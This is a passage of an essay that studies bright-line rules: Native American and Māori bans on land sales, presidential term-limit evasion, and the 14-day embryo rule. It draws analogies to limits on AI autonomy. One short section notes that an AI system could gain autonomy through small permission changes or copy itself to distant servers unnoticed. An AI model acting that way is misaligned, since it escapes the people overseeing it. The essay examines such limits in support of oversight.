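Adams sent a general, Edmund Gaines, to investigate. Campbell had said McIntosh had ten thousand followers, but Gaines put the number at no more than four hundred. In January 1826 Adams told the U.S. Senate that he had ratified the treaty believing that a large majority of the chiefs supported it. Since the Creek would not carry it out, he saw only two choices, war or a new agreement, and he preferred a new agreement.

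Creek leaders negotiated the new *Treaty with the Creeks* in Washington. Its first article declares the Indian Springs treaty "null and void," but in the second, the Creek still gave up most of their land in Georgia.

| Treaty | What the Creek gave up |
|---|---|
| 1814 | Large parts of Alabama and southern Georgia, after a war |
| 1818 | The small cession agreed at the meeting that banned further sales |
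| 1821 | Land between the Ocmulgee and Flint rivers |
| 1825 (annulled) | All remaining land in Georgia and about three million acres in Alabama |
| 1826 | Most of the remaining land in Georgia |
| 1827 | The rest of the land in Georgia |
| 1832 | All land east of the Mississippi |

The Creek did better in 1826 than McIntosh had done for them. They kept the three million acres in Alabama and received $247,600, including $30,000 for a late extension of the boundary, plus $20,000 a year forever. At 5 percent interest, the annual payment alone was worth $400,000, as much as the whole cash price in 1825. (The earlier treaty had also promised the nation land in the West, which the new one provided only for McIntosh's followers.)

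The United States also promised those followers up to $100,000, partly in return for their "exertions" in procuring the treaty it had just annulled. The Creek Nation had to pay the followers for the damage they had suffered. Anyone considering another illegal sale could see that the buyer might reward him even if the sale fell through.

Alabama soon extended its own laws over the remaining Creek land, in violation of the treaty, and Andrew Jackson supported this after he became president. The Creek ceded all of this land in 1832, and the army later forced most of them to move to what is now Oklahoma. As the Creek applied it, their law had stopped individuals from selling land without the nation's consent, but it did not stop the nation's recognized leaders from agreeing to a sale under pressure, which they did three times in six years.

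### The Cherokee and the Treaty of New Echota

The Cherokee punished private land sales before they had a statute against them. In 1807 Major Ridge, a rising leader, helped kill the chief Doublehead for selling tribal hunting grounds for his own profit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Cherokees vs. Andrew Jackson*, when the principal chief proposed a move to the West the following year, Ridge objected that the chief had made the plan "in a corner" instead of in council. James Mooney's *Myths of the Cherokee* (1900) dates the formal law to 1820. The law made it treason, punishable by death, to negotiate a sale of tribal land without the National Council's consent. Other accounts, including the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Cherokee Removal*, date the law to later in the 1820s, perhaps because the council renewed it.

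When commissioners pressed Cherokee leaders for land in 1823, they answered that each concession had led to a further demand and that they would never again cede "one foot more of land." Calhoun told them to prepare for removal. The Cherokee adopted a written constitution in 1827 and looked to American courts for protection. Georgia had jailed a missionary, Samuel Worcester, for refusing to swear allegiance to the state while he lived among the Cherokee. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that his imprisonment was unlawful, but Georgia held him for most of another year.

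By then Ridge, his son John and his nephew Elias Boudinot had concluded that the Cherokee would lose their land whatever they did and should get the best terms they could. Most Cherokee, led by Ross, disagreed. In December 1835, federal commissioners called a general council at New Echota, the Cherokee capital. They had announced that they would count everyone who stayed away as consenting, so a boycott could not stop the treaty. The treaty itself records this announcement (text published by Access Genealogy). Only a few hundred of roughly 16,000 Cherokee attended. On December 29 a small group signed away all the Cherokee land east of the Mississippi for $5 million and land in the West, and Ridge reportedly said that he had signed his death warrant.

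In a February 1836 petition to Congress, 3,352 Cherokee from just two districts denied that the treaty's signers had any authority from the council or the people (*History Timeline 1830s*, America's Best History). The Senate approved the treaty that May with the minimum number of votes it needed. The political scientist Christopher Rossi calls the treaty fraudulent in *The Blind Eye* (2021). Most Cherokee still refused to leave, so in 1838 soldiers rounded them up and sent them west. About 4,000 died, by the usual estimate. Altogether, the United States forced between 100,000 and 125,000 Native people out of the Southeast.

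In the West, the newcomers tried to form a single government with the Cherokee who had moved earlier, but a general council broke up in June 1839 after nearly two weeks without agreement. On June 22, groups of Ross's supporters shot Major Ridge on the road near the Arkansas border, dragged John Ridge from his bed and killed him, and killed Boudinot near the house he was building. According to All Things Cherokee, they justified the killings as enforcement of the land law, which Major Ridge had helped create.

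The Creek council had ordered McIntosh's execution within three months of his crime, and the execution helped undo the sale. The Cherokee killings came three and a half years after the Treaty of New Echota, without a trial, when the land was already gone. They also set off a feud. Royce, in *The Cherokee Nation of Indians* (1887), records further political murders before an 1846 treaty meant to reconcile the factions. In 1842, the Cherokee passed the ban on land sales again to protect their new country, this time requiring a conviction before a judge.

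### The Māori King movement

The 1840 Treaty of Waitangi guaranteed Māori tribes undisturbed possession of their lands. The colonial government then bought large areas, sometimes from people who did not represent all the owners. In 1854, meetings in the Taranaki and Waikato regions of the North Island resolved to keep all the land within certain boundaries, and those who joined swore to uphold this on pain of death. According to NZHistory's *A line in the sand*, when a group from Manukau Harbour tried to sell land on the lower Waikato River, a large armed party came down the river to mark the limit of permitted sales. In August 1854, opponents of another sale killed Rāwiri Waiaua and four other men near the town of New Plymouth. In response, the government stationed troops there to protect the settlers.

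The Kīngitanga, or Māori King movement, tried to combine such local bans into one. At a gathering at Pūkawa in 1856, tribes from both main islands put up a flagstaff and pegged ropes to the ground to represent their mountains, according to *Kīngitanga*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia. Two years later the Waikato chief Pōtatau Te Wherowhero became the first king. His supporters refused to sell their land, but they did not oppose settlement elsewhere or British authority over land that the Crown already owned. Two successive governors nevertheless treated the movement as a treasonable land league, according to NZHistory's *Slide to war*.

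The Māori King movement came late, though not as late as the Creek ban. By 1858 there were slightly more Europeans than Māori in New Zealand, and within a few years the Crown had bought almost all of the South Island, but Māori still held much of the interior of the North Island. Many tribes never accepted the king. An older account from Te Ara describes his authority as "neither wide nor effective," but adds that resistance to land sales grew wherever people recognized it.

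The government tested that resistance at Waitara, in Taranaki. In 1859 a man named Te Teira offered to sell the Crown about 600 acres there. Settlers wanted the site for a town and port, and expected the purchase to set a precedent for others. Wiremu Kīngi, the leading chief at Waitara, told the governor, "I will not permit the sale of Waitara to the Pākehā" (Europeans). Governor Thomas Gore Browne went ahead with the purchase. According to *War in Taranaki 1860–1863*, Kīngi's people peacefully obstructed the surveyors, and British troops attacked them on March 17, 1860.

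Some supporters of the king joined the fighting, although he had not wanted to be drawn in. That July, Browne tried to isolate the movement by inviting two hundred chiefs to a conference. In May 1863 his successor, George Grey, gave up the purchase. The government confiscated the land two years later anyway, much as the United States had annulled one Creek treaty and then taken most of the same land under the next.

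The movement's leaders had declared the Mangatāwhiri Stream an *aukati*, a line that others were not to cross. The stream was the movement's boundary with the settlements around Auckland. It was a very bright line, since anyone could see whether troops had crossed it. In January 1863 Grey announced that he would dig around the King movement until it fell. In an ultimatum dated July 11, he demanded that the Waikato chiefs pledge allegiance to Queen Victoria. British troops crossed the stream the next day, before Waikato Māori had received the ultimatum, according to NZHistory's *King Tāwhiao's reign*.

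The king's forces delayed the advance several times but could not stop it. The New World Encyclopedia's *New Zealand land wars* gives peak strengths in the wars of 1845 to 1872 of 18,000 men for the British and 5,000 for their Māori opponents. After a last battle at Ōrākau in April 1864, the movement withdrew south into the territory of its Ngāti Maniapoto allies. The government confiscated about 1.2 million acres in Waikato.

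### Failing to unite, and losing after uniting

The evidence only partly supports the idea that the three peoples lost their land because they could not agree on a limit, and that better coordination might have saved it. The clearest failure of coordination was at Indian Springs, where a minority of the Creek sold land against the nation's ban. Even there, the rest of the nation united well enough to punish the sale and get the treaty annulled.

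It is hard to know how deep that unity went. Campbell reported that many chiefs from the lower towns wanted to sell but kept quiet at Broken Arrow because they feared for their lives. He needed an excuse for his failure, and Gaines's count suggests that he greatly exaggerated the support for selling. But if he was even partly right, some chiefs went along with the ban because they feared the death penalty, not because they believed in it. When people support a limit out of fear of their neighbors, anyone who can offer them protection may be able to undermine it. Troup assured McIntosh that he would be safe, and the treaty promised the signers federal protection. These promises didn't save McIntosh's life, but they may have helped him gather signatures. The Creek did divide badly after 1832, as John Ellisor shows in *The Second Creek War* (2010). Some exploited their own people and others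 took up arms.

The Cherokee lost even though they had largely coordinated. They had a published law, an elected government and a petition with thousands of signatures, but a tiny group of sellers was enough to defeat them. A ban on selling land can fail even if nearly everyone obeys it, because the buyer decides whose signature to accept. Monroe had insisted on the consent of the whole Creek nation, and Adams set aside a treaty that lacked it. Ten years later, Jackson and the Senate accepted the Treaty of New Echota over the protests of the Cherokee government. The Cherokee rule was much the same as the Creek one, but this time the United States was willing to use force.

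New Zealand had both problems. Many tribes stayed out of the movement, and some fought for the Crown. But the members coordinated well enough that the government could no longer buy their land. This is how a bright line is supposed to work against gradual encroachment, by forcing the encroacher to either stop or start an open fight. Adams chose not to fight in 1826, but Grey, who had a much larger army, chose to fight in 1863.

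Earlier bans might have worked better. Crowell estimates that there were about 20,000 Creek in 1824, while the 1820 census counted about 341,000 people in Georgia alone. If the Creek had banned land sales in the 1740s, they would have faced a far weaker colony. But few Creek could then have known how many more demands would follow, so they had little reason to risk a war over one strip of coast.

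### Whether the bans were worth having

McIntosh's defenders see him as a realist who knew that the Georgians would eventually take the land, while his critics think he acted out of spite and greed, according to the University of West Georgia. The Ridges made a similar but stronger case for selling, since Georgia had already taken over much of the Cherokee country when they signed. If that argument was right, the bans kept these peoples from getting better terms. The experience of the Choctaw, who lived west of the Creek, is a rough test of it. They signed a removal treaty in 1830, before either the Creek or the Cherokee gave up the last of their eastern land, but the government still moved them in such haste that many died on the way.

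There is better evidence that the bans bought time. The Creek kept three million acres in Alabama for six more years and received higher payments for the land they gave up in Georgia. The Māori gained more. Sales by the king's supporters effectively stopped, and for about twenty years after the war the king ruled an independent territory in the middle of the North Island (Scoop, *The kīngitanga movement*). The government eventually got around the Māori ban through the Native Land Court, which converted customary ownership into titles held by named individuals, who could then sell. The movement survived this loss and still has a monarch. *Kīngitanga* (Papa and Meredith, 2012) describes it as one of New Zealand's most enduring political institutions.

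It is hard to say how much of this the bans achieved, because the king's territory was also difficult to invade and the colony had just paid for an expensive war. But the refusal to sell gave the tribes of the movement a common purpose and an institution to defend it. The Cherokee ban also expressed a common purpose, but the killings in its name in 1839 divided the nation for years.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

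The main weakness of the comparison with AI is the balance of force. The Creek did not have the power to stop Georgia. People still own the data centers that AI systems run on and can cut their electricity, so a limit on AI autonomy set now would be backed by far more force than the Creek law was in 1817. That advantage could shrink if essential services come to depend on the systems.

Land is also easier to watch than software. A cession needed a treaty, a survey and a boundary that people could walk along, though McIntosh still hid his part in the sale of 1821. An AI system can gain autonomy through thousands of small changes to permissions, none of which requires a signature, and a model can be copied to a distant server with no physical sign that people nearby could notice.

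Settlers and their governments planned how to get the land, whereas AI systems could gain control without anyone planning it. The closest counterpart to Campbell and Meriwether might then be a customer or a competing government looking for one developer willing to cross a bright line that the others observe, rather than an AI system.

The comparison is closer for rules that permit an act with approval. The Creek and Cherokee laws allowed land sales if the council consented, and a ban on AI copying itself without human approval would similarly allow copying that humans approved. Such a rule has to specify who may approve, or a developer could treat silence as consent, as the commissioners did at New Echota. Even then, the approvers may give way under pressure, as the Creek leaders did in 1826.

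## Presidential term limits

Citizens of a country with a presidential term limit have to defend it against the head of their own government, who usually commands the army, whereas the Creek, Cherokee and Māori had to defend their land bans against outsiders with larger armies. Most limits allow two terms of four to seven years, although some Latin American countries allow only one. Term limits spread in the 1990s as many countries became democracies, and enough presidents have since reached their limit for scholars to count how often the limits hold.

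### Why a number is easier to defend

A president can accumulate power gradually by lawful means. He appoints a few judges one year and the heads of a few agencies the next, and after fifteen years most of the officials who are supposed to check him owe him their jobs. A general rule against abuse of power does little to stop this, because people can always disagree about whether one more appointment is an abuse. A term limit avoids that dispute because it depends only on how long he has been in office.

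*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) describes term limits as bright-line rules that "anyone who can count" can apply. It contrasts China's presidential term limit with its constitutional guarantee of free speech, which the government routinely violates and has never amended. When Xi Jinping wanted the option of staying on as president after his second term, the legislature changed the constitution first, with 2,958 of 2,964 members in favor, even though he was unlikely to meet resistance with or without the amendment.

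Versteeg and colleagues, citing Weingast's model, argue that a proposal to change a term limit can also give opponents a focal point. A bill to extend the president's time in office gives churches, unions, students and rival parties the same grievance at the same time, even if they agree on little else and have hidden their opinions of him until then.

In *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011), Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins treat presidential term limits as precommitments, by which voters give up in advance the option of keeping a popular leader. They think the clarity of a term limit "very likely increases" the chance of enforcing it. But they describe the limit as a default rule, which a president with enough political support can overcome by amending the constitution.

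### How often presidents try to stay

Versteeg and colleagues found 234 cases in 106 countries in which a president's final permitted term ran out between 2000 and August 2018. In 60 of these, about a quarter, someone seriously tried to get around the limit. (They write that it was about a third, which does not match their counts.) Outside the strongest democracies, they put the share at about half. They counted formal steps, such as introducing an amendment, as attempts, but not jokes or passing remarks. In six cases the person who stood to benefit was a former or future president.

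| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Asking a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the president expects to control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

One of these successes was only legal. A court allowed Senegal's president, Abdoulaye Wade, to run again in 2012, but he lost the election, partly because voters were angry that he was running.

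None of the 60 attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution, as rulers did in nine earlier cases between 1870 and 1993. This supports the idea that openly breaching a clear limit has serious consequences for a ruler. But authoritarian rule has also changed. Most of the presidents who tried to stay first came to power through elections and governed through courts and legislatures, so they had other reasons to want to look lawful.

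Most of the amendments repealed term limits, but Rwanda's 2015 amendment made an exception for President Paul Kagame. It gave him one more seven-year term, after which a new limit of two five-year terms would apply to him. He could therefore stay until 2034, while later presidents could have only ten years each. Governments that restart the count under a new constitution redefine what counts as a term.

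A president can outflank a term limit by installing a controllable successor, giving up the office but trying to keep the power. Vladimir Putin managed this in 2008 by becoming prime minister while his ally Dmitry Medvedev held the Russian presidency, but the tactic usually fails. In 2002 Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, chose an inexperienced successor who he thought could "be guided." Senior members of Moi's party, whom he had passed over, joined the opposition and helped defeat his candidate.

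Popular resistance stopped 12 of the 15 amendments that failed. Four of the 12 presidents behind them gave up quickly, but the other eight pressed on and caused major unrest. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against him. The only national court to stop a president was Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010. He stepped down even though his approval rating had, by some reports, reached 90 percent. When Niger's court tried the same in 2009, President Mamadou Tandja replaced its judges and held his referendum anyway. The army overthrew him six months later.

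Courts more often helped presidents stay in office, playing some part in 30 percent of the successful evasions of term limits. A president who goes to court has to persuade only a few judges, whom he may have appointed himself, and there is no legislative vote for his opponents to organize against. Versteeg and colleagues therefore advise defenders of term limits to build broad movements rather than rely on judges.

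Later counts suggest that evasion has remained common. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) lists 14 African countries whose leaders had stayed beyond two terms by evading limits. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan 2026), a report for the advocacy group Freedom House, lists at least 36 countries worldwide whose current leaders have changed the rules to stay or benefited from such changes. One of these leaders is Uganda's Yoweri Museveni, who on taking power in 1986 blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power." Uganda's parliament repealed its two-term limit in 2005 and the age limit for presidents in 2017, and Museveni won a seventh term in January 2026. These figures do not show whether attempts have become more frequent or more successful, because they count leaders still in office, and those who evade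 limits stay longest.

### Burkina Faso

Blaise Compaoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in 1987, got past term limits twice before a third attempt failed. The 1991 constitution allowed two seven-year terms, but a 1997 amendment repealed that limit. A new limit of two five-year terms followed in 2000. Compaoré argued successfully that it did not cover the years he had already served, and he ran again in 2005 and 2010. This was redefinition, since the limit was still two terms but his earlier terms no longer counted.

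By 2014 Compaoré had run out of such arguments, so he tried to change the limit itself. On October 21 the government announced a bill to amend Article 37 of the constitution, which contained the limit. The Institute for Security Studies' *Compaoré's bid to extend his reign backfires in Burkina Faso* explains that the bill would have let a president win re-election twice instead of once. The government was sure of the majority it needed in the National Assembly, according to the institute's *The AU on Burkina Faso's 'Arab Spring'*.

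A week later, tens of thousands of people protested in the capital, Ouagadougou, and the second city, Bobo-Dioulasso, according to Brookings' *Burkina Faso Protests Extending Presidential Term Limits*. On October 30, the day of the planned vote, protesters burned the parliament building. Compaoré withdrew the bill and offered to lead a transition until elections, but the army forced him to resign. Chatham House's *How the people ousted a leader who overstayed his welcome* (2015) puts the crowds across the country at hundreds of thousands, perhaps a million. An army officer seized power on November 1, and a year later voters elected a civilian president.

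The bill gave the opposition a date and a place to gather. Opponents had also objected when Compaoré ran in 2005, but that dispute was over whether a new rule applied to old terms. It is harder to rally people over that question than against a plan to turn two terms into three. The opposition was also better prepared in 2014, because several of Compaoré's prominent allies had left him by January and founded their own party. But defending the limit did not secure democracy for long. Soldiers overthrew the new president in January 2022.

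### Bolivia and El Salvador

Evo Morales won Bolivia's presidency in 2005 and oversaw a new constitution, adopted in 2009, that limited presidents to two consecutive five-year terms. To get the constitution to a vote, he had promised to step down in 2014 if he won again in 2009. But in 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his first term did not count toward the limit, because it came before the new constitution, and he won a third term in 2014.

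After succeeding with redefinition, Morales tried repeal. In early 2016 he asked voters in a referendum to let him run yet again, and they narrowly refused. His party insisted that he would still be its candidate. In November 2017 the court removed the limit, although it appeared in four articles of the constitution. The judges reasoned that the limit violated the right to take part in politics under the American Convention on Human Rights, which they ranked above the constitution. They also argued that the constitution's drafters had wanted unlimited re-election and had accepted the limit only as a compromise. A court could use the second argument to set aside almost any limit that drafters had to negotiate.

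Bolivians elect the judges of this court, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of the legislature, which Morales's party dominated. The ruling was an extreme form of redefinition because it left the words of the limit in the constitution but allowed a president to serve any number of terms.

Morales ran in October 2019 and resigned that November, after mass protests over alleged fraud and after the head of the armed forces called on him to step down. It is hard to say how much the term limit contributed to his fall, since protesters were angry about both the vote count and the ignored referendum. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the convention, advised that there is no human right to indefinite re-election.

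El Salvador's constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row when Nayib Bukele took office in 2019. In May 2021 his party used its new two-thirds majority in the legislature to replace the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. That September the new judges ruled that a sitting president could run again if he took leave six months before the next term began. Bukele took leave, ran again, and won easily in February 2024. As in Bolivia, the judges redefined the limit without changing its text.

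El Salvador repealed its presidential term limits in two steps. Until January 2025, a constitutional amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures, so voters could object at the election in between. The legislature first changed that rule so that it could amend the constitution by itself. On July 31 it voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen terms from five years to six and abolish run-off elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential reelection and extends terms to six years* (2025). International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) adds that the legislature ratified the changes without debate and cut Bukele's current term by two years so that he can run under the new rules in 2027.

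By the time of the repeal, Bukele had been serving a second consecutive term for a year, so his opponents had little left to defend. In Nicaragua, too, a court ruling freed President Daniel Ortega from the limit in 2009, before an amendment abolished it in 2014. Defenders of a term limit who wait for an open repeal may therefore be too late.

A court that the president can't control can help enforce term limits. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, which hears final appeals from Guyana, overturned a Guyanese ruling that would have let a former president run again. Of the six attempts to evade term limits through the courts, this was the only one that failed.

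### Whether the limit matters or only the ruler's strength

Perhaps presidents who leave on time are mostly those who were too weak to stay, in which case the limit does little. The record of amendments gives this objection some support. All 16 attempts to abolish a limit succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add a single term failed. If people resisted in proportion to the size of the change, attempts to abolish limits should have failed more often than attempts to add a term. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that the strongest presidents try to abolish the limit, while those less sure of their position ask only for another term.

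Other constraints may explain why some presidents respect term limits. Ginsburg and colleagues find that leaders in established democracies usually comply, but those leaders also face independent courts, a free press and parties competing for office. American presidents kept to two terms without any constitutional limit until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940. Grothe and Vaughan report that over 85 percent of the presidents seeking to prolong their rule govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free.

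The number of attempts to evade term limits does not show how well the limits deter presidents, because there would be no attempts if the limits deterred every ambitious president or if all presidents were happy to retire. Versteeg and colleagues knew of no study that had isolated the effect of the limits. The same difficulty will arise with limits on AI, since a company that has never crossed one may never have wanted to.

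Cases in which the same ruler faced different challenges are more informative. Compaoré survived army mutinies and popular protests calling for his resignation in 2011, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Burkina Faso protesters remove Blaise Compaore from power, 2014*. Three years later, with a majority in the Assembly, he fell within days of proposing to change the term limit. He had lost important allies by then, so he may have been weaker. But the limit could have contributed to those losses too, because ambitious politicians have more reason to stay loyal to a president they expect to leave and make room for them.

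Malawi's president, Bakili Muluzi, tried to abolish the presidential term limit in July 2002 and fell three votes short of the two-thirds he needed. (The count of 16 successes out of 16 presumably leaves out this bill because the data have one entry for each expiring term.) Churches, students, business owners and foreign donors then joined forces against him. When he later asked for one extra term instead, opposition parties that had backed the first bill refused to support the milder one, and it never got out of committee. The case suggests that organized resistance can matter more than how much a president asks for, though the narrow defeat may also have made Muluzi look weaker.

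Other rulers faced serious resistance and stayed. In Cameroon, protests partly about the term limit turned into riots in 2008. President Paul Biya responded with force that left dozens dead, and his amendment removing the limit passed. In Burundi, a court allowed President Pierre Nkurunziza to run for a third term in 2015. Security forces fired on protesters, the government crushed a coup attempt, and he won the election. In Burkina Faso, by contrast, the army turned on the president. A term limit seems to help people act together, but that may not be enough if the security forces are willing to shoot protesters to keep the president in power.

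The legal scholars Dixon and Landau argue that leaders are more likely to obey a term limit if it bars only consecutive terms, because they can hope to return. Russia had such a limit in 2008, and Putin obeyed it by becoming prime minister. He returned to the presidency in 2012, and constitutional amendments passed in 2020 disregarded all his earlier terms, so he could remain in office until 2036.

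## The 14-day rule for embryos and the European Union's 3 percent deficit limit

The 14-day rule, like a limit on presidential terms, depends on something easy to count. British law makes it a crime to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and scientists in countries without such a law have mostly kept to the same limit. The European Union's deficit limit looks just as simple. Member states must keep each year's budget deficit within 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything their economy produces in a year. They have exceeded that limit well over a hundred times, and none has ever paid a fine for it. Both numbers were partly arbitrary, so arbitrariness alone cannot explain why the 14-day rule has held so much better.

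### Why the Warnock committee chose a number

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body, was born in England in 1978. IVF often leaves spare embryos, which scientists wanted to study. An American government advisory board proposed a 14-day limit on such research in 1979. Keeping an embryo alive in a dish was still a struggle then, and two weeks seemed more than enough, according to Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*

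In 1982 the British government set up a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Franklin (2019), in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, reconstructs its work from the archives. When the sixteen-member committee met in November 1983 to discuss embryo research, its staff had counted letters from the public. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected specifically to embryo experiments. Warnock had told the staff privately that she saw no objection to experiments at any stage, but the committee's secretary thought she recognized that public feeling required a cut-off.

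The committee considered limits of five or six days, when an embryo in the womb begins to implant; eleven or twelve days, when it finishes implanting; and fourteen days. An inspector at the Home Office had suggested twenty. The biologist Anne McLaren, a member of the committee, gave the reasons for fourteen. At about that time the primitive streak appears. This band of cells is the first visible sign of the body's layout, and from then on the embryo can no longer split into twins. As Cavaliere (2017) recounts in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, McLaren said that if she had to pick the stage at which "I began being me," it would be this one. The committee settled on fourteen days in December 1983, though three members refused to endorse any research on embryos.

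Warnock explained in a 2017 essay why she wanted the law to name a number of days rather than the streak. Under a limit based on the streak, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could claim that it was developing unusually slowly, and a court would need experts to settle each case. In a 2008 interview with Franklin and a colleague, she added that some other scientist would always argue that a different stage was more important. By contrast, "everyone can count up to 14," and inspectors can check a laboratory's records. She conceded that the committee could have picked a slightly different number.

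Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, after six years of public debate. Under the Act, research on an embryo must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, so researchers cannot study a slow-developing embryo for longer. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects the laboratories.

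Critics on both sides replied that nothing of moral importance separates a 13-day-old embryo from a 15-day-old one. As Cavaliere describes, they drew opposite conclusions. Some supporters of research wanted to continue for as long as laboratories could keep embryos alive, while opponents wanted a complete ban. Opponents also predicted that scientists would soon disregard the limit, as they thought doctors had disregarded limits on late abortion. Warnock thought the analogy was poor. In a late abortion, a person's urgent need may justify an exception. Nobody had a comparable need for an embryo in a dish to reach its fifteenth day, so the 14-day rule began without the sympathetic cases that usually lead to exceptions.

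### A limit that cost little until 2016

For most of its history, the 14-day rule forbade something nobody could do. When the Warnock committee reported in 1984, laboratories could not keep human embryos alive beyond five or six days, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021). Researchers gave up almost nothing by accepting the limit, while people who opposed all embryo research gave up their demand for a ban. Laboratories were slow to extend embryo survival, and the record before 2016 was nine days according to Warnock and about seven according to Cavaliere.

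The committee's staff warned in a 1983 briefing paper that the reasons for a cut-off "could be overturned by a breakthrough in technology." But Warnock told a conference in 2016 that the members had not expected the breakthrough to take more than thirty years, as reported in BioNews' *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule*.

In 2016 a team in Britain and another in the United States announced that they had grown human embryos for 12 to 13 days, stopping before the limit. Continuing past 14 days would have been a crime for the British scientists but not for the Americans, because the United States denies federal funding to embryo research but does not forbid private laboratories to do it. Five years later, Matthews and colleagues wrote that scientists still appeared to respect the limit whatever their national law required. This is better evidence for the rule than the decades before 2016,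 when no one had reported growing embryos that long. The evidence is still limited, because only a few laboratories had the skill to go further and they had plenty to learn from the days between the old record and the fourteenth.

Scientists also had a reason to defend the rule, because it had helped them win permission to do their research. Warnock believed that Parliament would never have allowed IVF or stem-cell research if the proposals had come from scientists alone, and she feared that trying to change the limit could put everything gained since 1990 at risk. A laboratory that broke the rule would have endangered its own license and the work of every other laboratory in the field, so each had a stake in the others' compliance, even if many would have preferred a looser limit.

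AI companies could easily agree to a limit that, like the 14-day rule when it was adopted, no one is yet able to cross. Years of compliance would be weak evidence that the companies would stop once they could cross it. An early agreement can still be useful if, as in Britain, it gives people time to set up a regulator and pass a law before anyone has a reason to resist them.

### Proposals to move the line

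The first large change came from scientists. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) publishes guidelines that many laboratories and journals follow, and these had prohibited growing embryos past 14 days. In May 2021 the society removed the prohibition without setting a later limit. It called for public discussion first, then review country by country and project by project. Robin Lovell-Badge, who led the revision, told Scientific American that he expected the review to get tougher the longer a researcher wanted to grow an embryo.

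The new guidelines replaced a bright line with case-by-case judgment, so outsiders can no longer tell whether a laboratory has gone too far by counting days. Matthews and colleagues note that ethics boards often reach different decisions on similar research. In *Weekly reads*, a column on stem-cell news, a longtime member of the society calls dropping the old limit without a clear replacement "unnecessarily risky". The change had no direct effect in the dozen or more countries where the 14-day rule is law. It mattered most in places like the United States, where the limit had rested largely on professional guidance.

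Several expert bodies have since proposed extending the limit to 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended this in 2023, according to BioNews' *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14-day limit* (2023). Britain's regulator, the HFEA, followed a year later, as BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said researchers were increasingly able to sustain embryos beyond 14 days and could gain valuable information by doing so. Researchers hope to learn why some pregnancies fail and how birth defects begin. Supporters of the 28-day limit, including a group of experts writing in *Nature*, also point to a new biological marker. The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, has closed by about day 28.

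Cavaliere doubts that benefit and feasibility are enough to justify a change. The same two arguments would apply again as soon as a laboratory could grow an embryo for 29 days. She values the 14-day rule because it was a compromise between people who still disagree about what an embryo is, and she thinks scientists will lose the public's trust if they drop a compromise once it restricts their work. However, if Parliament openly changed the limit once, thirty-odd years after the original law, that would hardly be a slide, provided the new limit was as easy to check as the old one.

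Warnock, who died in 2019, wanted to keep the 14-day limit for the time being. She thought researchers should first make full use of the days they already had, and that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" could block a slippery slope.

Britain still had the 14-day limit in December 2026, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' web page *Public dialogue*, updated on December 3. Only Parliament can change the limit. The council, an independent advisory body, has been reviewing it since early 2025. Its *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes conversations with about 200 people and a "citizens' summit" of 100 to 110 more, who discussed keeping, changing or removing the rule but did not vote on it. The council first planned to publish its findings in the summer of 2026, but by that April it had postponed publication to the autumn, according to the minutes in *14-day rule for Human Embryo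 Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026).

### Models that may fall outside the rule

While advisers debated the number of days, other scientists found a way to study the same stages of development without an embryo. They get stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue, to assemble into structures that resemble an early embryo. No egg or sperm is involved. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described models that resembled a 14-day-old embryo after about eight days of growth.

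A limit counted in days from fertilization does not fit embryo models, because they are not made by fertilization. The British rule's other limit, the appearance of the primitive streak, may not apply to them either. Matthews and colleagues explain that a model can skip stages, so in less than two weeks it could imitate events that an embryo reaches at around day 17, without ever forming a primitive streak. They found it unclear whether many countries' embryo laws covered such models. In 2021, Australia's regulator decided that one type of model met the legal definition of a human embryo.

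Whether getting around the rule this way defeats its purpose depends on what the purpose was. Someone who objects to using embryos because each could become a person may welcome an embryo model that cannot develop into a baby. This argument for using models weakens as they become more like embryos, because nobody can ethically test whether a very close model would survive in a womb.

In its targeted update of August 2025, the ISSCR responded by asking that every three-dimensional embryo model have a scientific justification, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. It prohibits transferring a model into a womb or growing one to the point where it might survive on its own. These prohibitions are fairly clear, but review committees will have to decide where each project stops within the wide range between a two-week-old structure and a viable one.

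### Where 3 percent came from

The European deficit limit began in France. François Mitterrand won the presidency in 1981, and his budget officials wanted a simple rule he could use to turn down ministers who asked for more money. One of them, Guy Abeille, told the newspaper *Le Parisien* in 2012 that he and a colleague had come up with 3 percent of GDP in less than an hour, without any theory behind it.

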